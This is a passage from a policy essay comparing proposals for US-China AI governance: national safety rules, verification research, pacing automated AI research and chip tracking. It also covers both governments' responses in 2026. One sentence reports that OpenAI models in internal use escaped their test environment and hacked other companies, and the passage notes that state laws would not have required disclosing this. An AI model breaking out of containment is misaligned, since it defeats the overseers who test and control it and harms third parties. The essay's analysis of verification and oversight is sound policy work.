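IFP has a better answer, which is that a longer lead would let American companies spend more of their computing on safety. However, competing companies might not use the lead that way without a domestic rule, and Dodge and Hochberg propose none. A longer lead could also make limits harder to negotiate, because it would give the United States less reason to accept them, even if it might give China more.

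### Separate national rules

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that each country regulate its own AI companies for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "AI safety in parallel." He doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now and would treat any such agreement as a bonus. The case for this approach is that neither government wants its own companies to lose control of a model or help someone make a new pathogen.

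This response depends least on the four premises. A government can order its own companies to open their records, so it does not have to find a unit that a rival can count or persuade a rival to admit inspectors. It can also revise its rules without another country's agreement.

Promises matter only when officials tell each other what they are doing at home. Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other at its word, but experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and how to test for it. He acknowledges that this does not guarantee action.

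He would also exchange safety methods. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. But he would not loosen chip controls in return for China adopting safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would carry them out badly.

Both countries already have some rules. China requires companies to register and test models, and it regulates AI-generated content and companion chatbots. The United States has improvised. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration runs what amounts to a secret licensing system, and it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. State laws leave large gaps. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's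 would have required OpenAI to disclose that models in internal use had escaped their test environment and hacked other companies.

The main weakness of separate rules is that a government may drop them when they slow its companies down. Suppose a month of extra testing in one country prevents 10 units of harm, half at home and half abroad, but the country loses 8 units if its rival uses the month to get ahead. Acting alone, the country gains 5 and loses 8, so it skips the tests. If both countries tested for a month, neither would fall behind and both would be safer.

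Sheehan replies that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst. In the example, if American officials learned enough to think there was an even chance that China would also spend a month on testing, the expected harm from falling behind would drop from 8 to 4, and the tests would be worthwhile. This works only for a government that mainly fears falling behind, because one that wanted to pull ahead would see China's month of testing as an opportunity. Sheehan accepts that parallel rules may not be enough.

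### Preparing to verify a limit before agreeing on one

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems were close to doing AI research without people, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter did not say how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

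In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that.

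Under IFP's proposed pacing policy, experts would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into serving customers and developing new applications. The policy would not slow companies before then. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree on the policy, since those who expect no company to reach a threshold would lose little by accepting one.

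IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closed data centres. Better technology for verifying AI agreements would allow narrower rules, but by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on it. IFP wants government, companies and charities to form a consortium that would fund prototypes and shared test hardware, and eventually build a data centre designed for verification.

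One of the competitions IFP proposes would give each team a small cluster of chips and have the teams sign mock agreements. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. This is close to a test that could refute the claim that no AI agreement can be verified. IFP would open the competition to national AI institutes, companies and others, but it does not mention Chinese teams. A result produced without Chinese engineers might not convince Beijing.

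IFP treats the lack of a countable unit as an engineering problem, but its version of pacing makes dual use harder to handle. The MIRI draft would cap every large training run. IFP's thresholds would apply to AI research but let companies use the same chips to serve customers, so a verifier would have to know how the chips were being used as well as how many there were. IFP suggests devices that infer the type of work from measurements such as power use, but says none of these technologies is mature.

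The more serious objection is that verification tools may take too long to develop. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while the Oxford researchers thought that serious checks on data centres would take five years to develop. IFP's fallback is to have American intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign computing on their own. It also argues that work on verification would be useful even without a treaty. For example, companies could prove to each other that they were not training models on dangerous virology data. Preparing is therefore low-risk, but the tools may still not be ready in time.

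Scher and colleagues' argument against waiting also applies to IFP's thresholds, since experts might set them too high. IFP is unsure how close the danger is. It reports that Anthropic's own tests show faster progress with its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

### How Washington and Beijing have responded

Neither government has agreed to slow down. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." After meeting Xi later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. By November he was promising "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

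If Washington refuses to pause only because it expects China to continue, a reliable way to verify a Chinese pause would remove the obstacle. But verification would not help if Washington refuses because it wants to stay ahead, as Trump's stated reason suggests.

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions. These were that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States first apply any rules to its own companies. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

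The Center for American Progress sees an opportunity here. It suggests that Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American company losing control of a model than about a Chinese company doing so, because the resulting chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also thinks American investigations and state laws already mostly meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet, since either government can reject a proposal by calling the danger mere competition.

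The think tank wanted the September talks to produce an emergency channel, a narrow definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced a channel and a regular dialogue, but no agreement to slow development.

### Early steps that the proposals still need

Only Dodge and Hochberg would do without any joint steps. The stages in the MIRI appendix, Sheehan's plan and IFP's recommendations all begin with talks between the two governments, and even denial shares one practical task with the treaty proposals:

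| Early step | Comprehensive treaty | Denying chips | National rules | Verification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with Chinese officials | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanging safety tests or guidelines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developing verification equipment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Finding out where advanced chips are | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to compare guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification methods each side would accept. The two countries would then be doing technical work together before any negotiation over limits, as seismologists did before the complete test ban. Scher and colleagues also put research on verification in their first stage, so for the next few years supporters of their treaty and supporters of IFP's plan could want many of the same things.

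Chip tracking could progress even if the talks failed. IFP supports a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, mainly to prevent smuggling. IFP also wants a register of chip sales, which could later help with verification. American satellites photographed Soviet missile bases for more than a decade before the United States also used the pictures to verify compliance with SALT I. Location checks on chips could likewise be used later to verify an AI agreement, but only for chips that China still buys from American companies.
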